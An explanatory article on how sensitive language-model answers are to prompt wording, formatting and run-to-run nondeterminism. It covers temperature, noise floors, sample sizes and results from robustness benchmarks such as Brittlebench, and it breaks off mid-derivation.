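# How sensitive language model answers are to context, and how to test their uncertainty

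## What a prompt does and which changes should not matter

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and people use it through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions, compare things, decide what to buy and get advice. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: the question, any instructions, and any documents or earlier conversation. The context is everything in the prompt except the question.

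Prompt sensitivity is the extent to which a model's output changes when someone alters the prompt in a way that should not affect the answer, such as rewording the question or adding an unrelated sentence. Someone who asks a question only once cannot tell whether a slightly different prompt would have produced a different answer. This makes sensitivity hard to separate from uncertainty. Users would naturally look to the model's confidence for a warning that small changes could overturn an answer, but that confidence may not be reliable. Both problems arise from how a model produces an answer.

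### From prompt to answer

Software called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Models split text differently, and according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 can turn the same content into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models did. A synonym or a typing error also changes the sequence of tokens, even where a human reader would barely notice.

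The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. After the last layer, the numbers at the last position reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses them to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. An irrelevant sentence in the prompt goes through the same calculation as the question.

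*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through the next step with a toy vocabulary of three words. The prompt is "The dog chased", and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". A formula called softmax turns each score $z_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each next token is. Low temperatures exaggerate the lead of the top candidate and high ones shrink it:

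| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.117 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.304 | 0.194 |

(The paper prints 0.90 for "cat" at temperature 0.5, but its own scores give 0.864.) The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end. A run is one answer produced this way from one prompt. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

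### How a small shift changes an answer

Suppose a weak model can give only two answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", Canberra, which is correct, and Sydney, which is wrong. The probability that it answers Canberra is $1/(1+e^{-d/\tau})$, where $d$ is Canberra's score minus Sydney's and $\tau$ is the temperature. If Canberra's score is 0.1 higher, the model answers Canberra in 52.5% of runs at temperature 1.

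Now suppose someone asks "Which city is Australia's capital?" instead, and the new tokens move the gap by 0.2, so that Sydney leads by 0.1. At temperature 1, Canberra's share falls to 47.5%, too small a change to notice in a handful of runs. At temperature 0, the answer switches from always Canberra to always Sydney. Such a switch between two runs or two versions of a prompt is called a flip. If Canberra had led by 3 at first, the same shift would have lowered its share from 95.3% to 94.3% at temperature 1, and the answer at temperature 0 would have stayed Canberra.

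The numbers are invented, but the example accounts for much of what testers see. Whether an answer flips depends on how much the change shifts the candidates' probabilities and how close those probabilities already were. Temperature 0 hides small shifts on most questions and magnifies them on the few where the candidates were nearly tied.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's scores partly because of how the model is trained. Developers first train it to predict the next token of existing text, so its output depends on how common a string of words is as well as on whether it is correct. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts tests of GPT-4 that show this. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" far more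 often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they show how a feature with no bearing on the right answer can affect a model's answer.

### When nothing changes

A tester can send the same prompt twice and get two different answers. Above temperature 0, random sampling explains the difference. Temperature 0 should eliminate it, but the answers still sometimes differ.

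The AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, at temperature 0, and reported the results in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

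The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The order a server uses depends on how many users' requests it is processing together, which varies from moment to moment. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct, and a grader interested in the birthplace would have counted one answer rather than the 80 found by comparing whole texts.

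Few outside testers can rewrite a provider's routines, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs to its service may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few points between repeated runs at nominally fixed settings. The effect was largest for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, so an early difference between runs can grow.

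Many recent models do not let users set the temperature. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 rejects a temperature value, and according to Anthropic's guide, so does Claude Fable 5. Moonshot AI lists temperature as fixed on its Kimi K2.6. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, requested temperature 0 on every call, but found that OpenAI's reasoning models sampled at their default instead, without returning an error. A report that states "temperature 0" may therefore describe a setting that never took effect.

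Whatever its cause, this variation sets the noise floor, the amount of apparent change a test would show by chance alone. The effect of any prompt edit has to exceed that floor to be detectable.

### Changes that should not matter

A meaning-preserving change leaves both the correct answer and the information needed to reach it the same. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of rewording "What is the official language of France?" as "Which language holds official status in France?", whereas "What is the national currency of France?" keeps the topic but asks for something else. Adding irrelevant text also counts as a meaning-preserving change, provided the text really is irrelevant.

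The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) uses a pair of requests that differ by a single word, one about the hunting behaviour of domestic cats and one about their sleeping behaviour, and a sensible model would answer them differently. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tested 23 models, required each new version to be true under exactly the same conditions as the old one, a stricter criterion than similarity. For the synonym swaps, a language model wrote the new version and had to list every substitution. Such a list is useful in any test because a person can check it. If an automatic paraphrase alters the question and nobody notices, the result will look like a fault in the model under test.

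Instructions are a harder case because emphasis is part of what they convey. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs and the three labels stayed the same, but the instruction was either neutral or drew attention to one of the three relations. Depending on the model, the label changed with the instruction for 24% to 57% of the pairs. The direction of the change depended on what the instruction stressed. Mistral-7B correctly labelled 19% of the true contradictions under the neutral instruction, 45% when the instruction stressed contradiction, and 1% when it stressed uncertainty.

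The correct label never changed, so a reliable model should have given the same answer each time. The figures are high partly because the researchers wrote the instructions to pressure the model, counted a pair if any two of four instructions produced different answers, and used models far weaker than the leading ones. Recording which way answers move is still useful in other tests, because accuracy can stay level while one kind of error replaces another.

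### Changes that should matter

A model should change its answer when an edit to the prompt adds new evidence, removes a premise the answer needs, or reverses the task with a single word, but not when the edit preserves the prompt's meaning. Stability by itself is therefore a bad target, because a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in every run and under every wording is perfectly stable but wrong.

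Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested both halves of that requirement. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and gave altered versions to six leading models of mid-2025. They removed progressively more text from some versions and swapped a pivotal word in others, such as "max" for "min". They then ran the models' code against the tests for the original problem, so a pass after a word swap meant that the model had solved the original problem instead of the one it was given.

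Even after the heaviest deletions, 85% of the programs passed. After word swaps, only 54% stopped passing, so nearly half still solved the original exercise. Much of this depended on the descriptive name of the function to write. Replacing that name with a neutral placeholder cut pass rates by 10 to 21 percentage points. The models seem to have matched the name to a familiar exercise and reproduced its solution.

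The researchers counted any failing program as a response to the edit, but some must have been broken for other reasons (8% to 15% of the unaltered problems failed as well), so 54% probably overstates how often the models responded to the edit. It is also unclear how much text was deleted. The paper reports that 90% of the prompt was removed, but it also describes ten steps that each removed 10% of the remaining text, which would leave about a third. Whether passing after such deletions is a merit is debatable, because with most of the problem statement gone, it might have been better to ask what the user wanted.

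*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of stable error. Suppose someone ranks four items A, B, C, D from best to worst. That ranking does not settle whether they would rather have A and D together or B and C together. In 60 comparisons of bundles that the stated preferences left open, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B never declined to choose or replied that the information was insufficient. They behaved the same way at temperature 0 and temperature 1. Both models would have received full marks on a test that rewarded only consistency.

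### Uncertainty and calibration

A model's answers can reasonably vary when a question is ambiguous. For example, when asked for the capital of Bolivia, a model might answer Sucre in some runs and La Paz in others. The constitution names Sucre, but the government sits in La Paz. This uncertainty would remain even if the model knew more about Bolivia, but a more exact question would remove it.

Uncertainty can also come from ignorance, when a single correct answer exists but the model lacks the information to give it. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting training text. Barolo's example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024. Without a search tool or a document in the prompt, it had no information about events between those dates. Rewording a question about those events would not help, but adding a relevant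 document would.

The two can look alike from outside, since both may make the answers vary. Ignorance may also produce the same invented answer every time. *Wrong and More Confident* treats inconsistency over repeated runs as a sign that the model has not committed to one answer. But we can't infer from consistency that an answer is correct.

Users need a model's confidence to match its accuracy, which is called calibration. If a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets about 70 right, it is well calibrated at that level, even though about 30 of its answers are wrong. If it gets only 50 right, it is overconfident. A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated.

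A model's confidence can't be used directly either. A token's probability measures how likely the model is to produce that token next, so two correct wordings of an answer, such as the two for Feynman's birthplace, split the probability between them. Verbalized confidence, a figure the model states in words, has other problems. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 estimated the probabilities of logically related events. By the rules of probability, certain sums of these estimates must equal zero, such as the chance that something happens plus the chance that it doesn't, minus one. GPT-4's sums systematically differed from zero.

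### The order of work

The following order works best for studying all this in one model, because each step produces something used in the next.

1. Choose questions whose answers someone can check. Decide beforehand what counts as the same answer, and record the exact model and the settings that actually took effect.
2. Send every prompt repeatedly without changing it, to find the noise floor.
3. Make meaning-preserving changes one at a time: wording and format, then irrelevant text, then the order of two items. Compare the flips with those from plain repetition.
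4. Repeat the comparison on the tasks that people will use the model for, such as product recommendations, AI search or medical advice, where there may be no single correct answer to grade against.
5. Obtain a measure of confidence for each answer and score it against the outcomes.
6. Take away information that the answer requires, or add sources that disagree, and check that the answer or the confidence moves.
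7. Look for the cause of any sensitivity and try to reduce it, then run the earlier tests again, including step 6, since a remedy that steadies the answers may also stop the model from responding to evidence.

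## Repeating one prompt to measure chance variation

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs. A tester sends the prompt once, rewords it, sends it again, and a right answer becomes a wrong one. The rewording may have had nothing to do with it. Two runs of the unchanged prompt differ in correctness whenever one is right and the other wrong, and the probability of that is

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

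The noise floor for this question is therefore a flip rate of 42%. If the tester compares 20 runs of the original with 20 runs of the rewording, pair by pair, chance alone will produce about 8.4 flips on average. Nine flips, a rate of 45%, would be almost no evidence of prompt sensitivity, but a tester who hadn't repeated the unchanged prompt could mistake them for a severe case of it.

Flip rates can also be insensitive to changes in accuracy. If the model is right with probability $p$ under the old wording and $q$ under the new one, the flip rate is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.7, a fall in accuracy of 7.5 points raises the flip rate by only 3 points. When $p$ is 0.5, the flip rate is 50% whatever $q$ is, even if the new wording makes the model right every time. For questions where the model's answers vary between runs, the share of correct runs under each wording is a better comparison.

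Overall accuracy does not reveal the floor for a set of questions. A model that scores 70% might answer each question correctly in 70% of runs, for a floor of 42%, or it might always get the same 70% of questions right, for a floor of zero. A tester also can't assume that one model's floor applies to another. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer survey questions on behalf of people described to them, ten times each at temperature 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

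### How many runs are enough

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured share and the true share $p$. For $n$ independent runs it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.10 when $p = 0.7$ and $n = 20$. The difference between two such sets of runs includes the error of both, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.21/20}$, or about 0.145. By convention, a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors is considered statistically significant.

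| Runs per wording | Standard error of one share | Standard error of the difference | Difference that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 57 points |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 28 points |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.065 | 13 points |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 6 points |

The formula is only a rough guide at five runs. With 20 runs, a rewording would have to cut accuracy from 70% to about 42% before the tester could be confident of an effect. If the true difference equals the figure in the last column, the measured difference will still fall below that figure in about half of all tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% on a single question, a tester needs about 350 runs of each wording.

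Few testers will do that for every question, and most don't need to, because they want to know about a type of question rather than one example. If accuracy is near 70% on each of 100 questions, running each of two wordings five times per question gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the average difference in accuracy on those questions. However, that average can hide the effects of a rewording that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

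Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of chance variation in such a score. Prediction noise comes from different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from having picked these questions rather than others like them. For $N$ questions with $K$ runs of each, the standard error that follows from this split is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}/K}{N}}$$

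More runs shrink only the second term. A tester can shrink the first by taking the difference between the two wordings on each question before averaging, so that a hard question counts as hard for both. In Wang's example, two models each answer 164 programming problems. If the analysis uses one run of each model and ignores that both faced the same problems, a gap must be about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. Pairing the problems and averaging over many runs lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. In more than 100,000 comparisons of models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger term after pairing, so repeated runs are generally worthwhile. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also recommends splitting the variation in scores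 by source. With enough questions, a tester can also estimate the floor by resampling the repeated runs (the bootstrap).

A small pilot is the best way to choose $K$, because prediction noise varies so much. In simulated tests of brand recommendations, *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that five runs detected even a large effect less than 20% of the time.

### Seven hundred hypotheses, ten times each

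In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true or false, repeating the identical prompt ten times for each one. They compared its answers with the published findings. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and again with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all runs | 76.5% | 80% |
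| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |

*AI gets a D*, the announcement from the lead researcher's university, Washington State, gives the consistency figure as 73%. That figure excludes the hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong every time, even though those answers were just as consistent. When they are included, ChatGPT gave the same answer every time for 86.8% of the hypotheses in 2025 and a mixture of answers for about 95 of them. "There were several cases where there were five true, five false," Cicek said.

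The variation was therefore concentrated in a small part of the set. Even if all 95 mixed cases had split five to five, two runs would have differed on only about 7% of the hypotheses. If the model had instead had an 80% chance of answering each hypothesis correctly, two runs would have differed on 32% of them, and only 11% would have been right all ten times.

Ten runs can miss some variation, though. If a model gives the other answer 5% of the time, it will produce ten identical answers in 60% of such tests. After ten identical answers, a tester can be 95% confident only that the other answer has a probability below about 26%.

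The bigger problem in this study was bias. When the research had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time, because it nearly always answered "true". Given that figure and the overall accuracy of 80%, at most 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, so GPT-5 mini beat it by at most 4 points. Cicek and colleagues adjusted the 80% for guessing and got 60%, but they assumed that a guesser would be right half the time. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been correct because, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, a published result does not prove a hypothesis true or false.

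### Why temperature 0 does not give a floor of zero

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but leaves the rounding differences that produced 80 different texts about Richard Feynman. Thinking Machines looked for the cause by multiplying two tables of numbers on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most models. The results for one row changed depending on whether the row was multiplied alone or with the rest of its table. When the same two full tables were multiplied 1,000 times on one GPU, every result was identical to the last digit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the differences arise because a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

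The same prompt can get different answers because the software divides up the model's calculations differently depending on how many requests the server is processing. Each step involves very long sums. When there are many requests, the software can give each core whole sums to work through. When there are few, that would leave cores idle, so it may split a sum between several cores and then add up the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, which can change the result. A server that received the same set of requests would return the same answers, but a tester can't control what other users send. Fixing the order of addition is slower. In Thinking Machines' trial, 1,000 requests to a small model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of its two fixed-order versions.

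Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the resulting shifts in four small open models. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of simultaneous requests, and found that accuracy and answer length varied between them even at temperature 0. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 almost eliminated the variation. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs on identical hardware by switching between two 16-bit formats.

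*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements for commercial services. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, then sent identical requests a day later. The full ranking was the same in 78 cases, the top candidate in 95, and the order of any two candidates in 98.6% of comparisons. The floor for chance variation in this one experiment is therefore 22%, 5% or 1.4%, depending on what counts as the same answer.

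A follow-up showed that the day's wait made no difference, as pairs of batches sent on the same day agreed on 80.5% of full rankings and pairs from different days on 80.0%. Agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers' models. Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server with fixed-order routines. Agreement was 98.7% when the server was otherwise idle but fell to 89% when it was handling eight other streams of requests, so the routines did not guarantee identical output on this server, although they had for Thinking Machines. These figures are close to a worst case, because many of the candidates were nearly tied and any swap in a ranking of ten counts as a change.

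Zhu and Zhang had planned to use the rankings in a different study and required 99% agreement before going ahead, without first checking what agreement was achievable. They estimate that a pilot with 2% of the calls would have shown that the requirement could not be met.

### Fixing the temperature or sampling as users would

The main argument for testing at temperature 0 is that it takes fewer repeats. *M-GATE* argues that the remaining variation affects only the few items where the model's top answers are almost equally likely, whereas sampling can change any answer the model is less than certain of. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that 24% of repeated runs of the older model GPT-4o mini gave distinct texts at temperature 0, compared with 99% at 0.7. Anyone whose software runs at temperature 0 should test it at that setting.

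The argument against using temperature 0 is that it hides uncertainty instead of removing it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites this warning from the researcher Evan Miller. His figures can be reconstructed from a set of true/false questions on which the model's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer's score is 1/4. Of this, 1/6 is prediction noise, which repeated runs can average away, and the other 1/12 is data noise, which comes from differences between questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to be right on questions where its chance was above one half and wrong on the rest. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now data noise, which repeated runs can't reduce.

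Temperature 0 can also change the average. If high chances of success are more common than low ones, in direct proportion to their size, true accuracy is 2/3 but the model scores 3/4 at temperature 0. (*GYROval* presents the change in variance and the change in average as one case, but they require different sets of questions.)

Temperature may have little effect on accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested several models that search for information in steps on 20 questions, with five runs at each of three temperatures. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points for any model, although Gemini 3 Pro's average number of distinct action sequences per question rose from 1 at temperature 0 to 2.2 at 0.7. Twenty questions are too few to rule out a shift of several points.

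To find out what ordinary users will experience, it makes more sense to sample many times at the setting they get. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) did this for questions about bird flu, sending each prompt 30 times at temperature 1.0 to match the consumer products. Sampling at the default setting is also the only option for the many recent models that do not accept a temperature. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), another survey simulation, used temperature 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but had to leave GPT-5-mini at its default, so it ran a separate repeat test on GPT-5-mini.

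Repeated runs also show whether a setting took effect. In the study of search agents, Gemini 3 Pro at first gave identical sequences of actions in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until the researchers changed a second sampling setting. Fixing the seed, the number software uses to generate its random draws, is also unreliable on a hosted service. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a fixed seed reproduced all 34 repeated calls on the researchers' own server but none of the four they could compare on an outside server.

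The repeats should alternate with the changed prompts rather than run a week earlier, because the service can change in between. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) monitored one open model, Kimi K2, at several providers in late 2025. The service run by the model's developer, Moonshot AI, was stable throughout November, while nearly every check at another provider detected a change. In December, a third provider's outputs changed after a hardware failure forced it to move to different machines. If a tester had measured chance variation before that move and tested the rewordings after it, the effect of changing machines would have looked like prompt sensitivity.

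## Changing the wording and format of a question

After measuring how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, a tester edits the prompt to see whether they vary more. The tester chooses several kinds of edit, checks that each edited question still has the same correct answer, and sends every version to every model at the same settings. The scoring needs as much care as the edits, because a scoring program can count a change in how a model writes its answer as a change in the answer itself.

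In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that included a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. How well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another, so the result of comparing models in a single format depends partly on which format the tester picked.

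Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did the same for the wording of instructions, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 5,000 reworded instructions. One task asked for a word without a particular letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in its instructions lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. All these models are now several generations old, so the effect sizes are mostly of historical interest.

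### Choosing the edits and checking them

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, provide a useful checklist of edits, along with the most thorough recent results. They sort the edits into four groups:

| Group | Edits | Settings in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted function words, extra spaces, split or merged words | Each word has a 50% chance of typos and a 30% chance of a split or merge |
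| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or new lines around the prompt | Five characters at each end |
| Augmentation | An added persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase | One addition |
| Paraphrase | New words, new sentence structure, or free rewriting | GPT-4o writes the new version |

The number of edits matters as much as the kind. Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos in prompts for two large open models and found that accuracy fell more or less steadily as the number rose. A figure for sensitivity to typos therefore means little without the typo rate. A prompt with typos in half its words is much messier than most people's messages, so a tester who wants to know what users will experience should copy the rate from real messages.

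After a question is edited, the tester needs to confirm that its meaning hasn't changed. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words), and it found five changes of meaning. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. The failures involved small words that were essential to the meaning, for example where an edit split "greater than" or removed "of" from a statement about quantities.

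Automatic paraphrases need closer checking. A human reviewer accepted 90% of the paraphrases in one of Mizrahi and colleagues' two main collections and 84% in the other. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), the share that passed a human check ranged from 33% to 92%, depending on the kind of change and the model that wrote it. Annotators in that study also rejected sentences that sounded unnatural, so not every rejection reflects a change of meaning.

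An edit that is harmless in one task can sharply lower scores on another. HumanEval is a programming test whose prompts contain the beginning of a program. Word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's HumanEval score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because models copied the damage into their own code, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which can't run. Romanou and colleagues treat this as sensitivity to the surface of the prompt. But continuing a damaged program is arguably a different task from continuing an intact one, and these figures shouldn't be averaged with those for ordinary questions.

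One rewording is not enough to test whether a model's correctness depends on how a question is worded. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave eight open models many versions of each problem. One randomly chosen rewording revealed only 30% of the problems that models answered correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Five rewordings revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%.

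### Reporting the mean, the worst case and the ranking

The mean accuracy over all versions estimates the accuracy people will get if they phrase questions their own way. Someone building a product around one fixed instruction cares more about the accuracy of the best version, which Mizrahi and colleagues call maximum performance. They advise choosing that instruction on one set of questions and confirming it on another, because the top score among many versions is usually partly luck. They also combine the two measures by multiplying the maximum by one minus the gap between maximum and mean. A model with a maximum of 0.80 and a mean of 0.60 scores $0.80 \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.64$.

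Papers define "worst case" differently. *Brittlebench* uses the accuracy under the single most damaging edit. *The Wording Effect* counts a problem as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. By that second definition, the open model Phi-4's accuracy fell from 93.4% on the original wording of 500 school mathematics problems to 38.2% in the worst case.

This sounds like a collapse, but it is compatible with no fall in average accuracy at all. Suppose a model has a 93.4% chance of being right on each version of a problem, and its errors on different versions are unrelated. It will get 14 versions all right with probability

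$$0.934^{14} = 0.38$$

The 14 versions are the original question and 13 rewordings. Thakur and colleagues mention 13 rewordings when discussing their results, but they also give an average of about 20. Adding versions can only lower this kind of worst-case score, so a report that uses it has to state how many versions there were. The paper also finds that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain when questions are reworded, largely because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

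Phi-4 may have been right in some of the cases counted as failures. Language models wrote and checked the rewordings, and no human reviewed them. In one example in the paper, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a series of smaller questions, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. The paper prints only an abridged version of the reworded problem, which gives none of the thicknesses. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4's reply was correct.

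For questions without a correct answer, *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a consistency ratio, which is the share of a question's versions that produce the most common answer. If seven out of ten versions produce "yes", the ratio is 0.7. With only two possible answers, the ratio can't fall below 0.5, so 0.6 on a yes/no question is a poor result.

Testers who compare models should also check whether the edits change their order. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ models without ties is

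$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of places a model moves. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With six models, a swap between two neighbours gives $1 - 12/210$, or about 0.94.

### Results from *Brittlebench*

The revised version of *Brittlebench*, dated October 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The main results come from six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature 0 and GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning, so the GPT-5 figures don't describe the model at its best. For each group of edits, the table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging edit:

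| Model | Accuracy without edits | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
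| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

The average edit did less harm. Across all six word-level edits, Claude lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. Runs of extra spaces scattered through the text hurt Claude the most, more than typos, which lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points. Padding the prompt hardly affected the two commercial models, and five extra spaces at each end raised Claude's accuracy by 1.5 points. Five quotation marks at each end lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 16.5 points, but lowered the smaller Qwen3 4B's by less than half as much.

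GPT-5 was the only model whose score fell by more than 1.2 points when the questions were paraphrased, and two of the Llama models improved with all three kinds of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by paraphrasing them into more standard language. If so, scores might fall more with paraphrases written by real users.

Every edit outside the padding group lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including adding spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered Claude's score by only 0.2. Because such different edits produced such similar losses, the cause may be something other than the wording, such as a change in how often the model puts its answer where the scoring program looks for it. The estimate of GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points, because the loss varied so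 much between the six tests.

A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure treats a swap between two near-equal models the same as a complete reshuffle, so the average rank correlation is a better measure of how much the order changed. It was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, close to the value for one swap between neighbouring models, but only 0.63 for new lines around the prompt, which means that several models moved. The comparison did not include the two commercial models.

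Asking Claude to reason step by step before answering did little to reduce the accuracy it lost when prompts contained small errors. Romanou and colleagues tested this with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Without the reasoning, these edits lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. Reasoning made Claude slightly more accurate on both clean and edited prompts, but it made the drop only about 15% smaller.

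### Separating difficult questions from sensitive ones

Romanou and colleagues tested whether a model fails the same questions under every wording or different ones each time, which an average drop does not show. They split the variation in the scores into two parts, much as Wang did for repeated runs.

Give each answer a mark of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all $N$ questions. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the variance of all the marks is simply $\bar p - \bar p^2$. Subtracting and adding the average of $p_i^2$ gives

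$$\bar p - \bar p^2 = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2 - \bar p^2\right) + \left(\bar p - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

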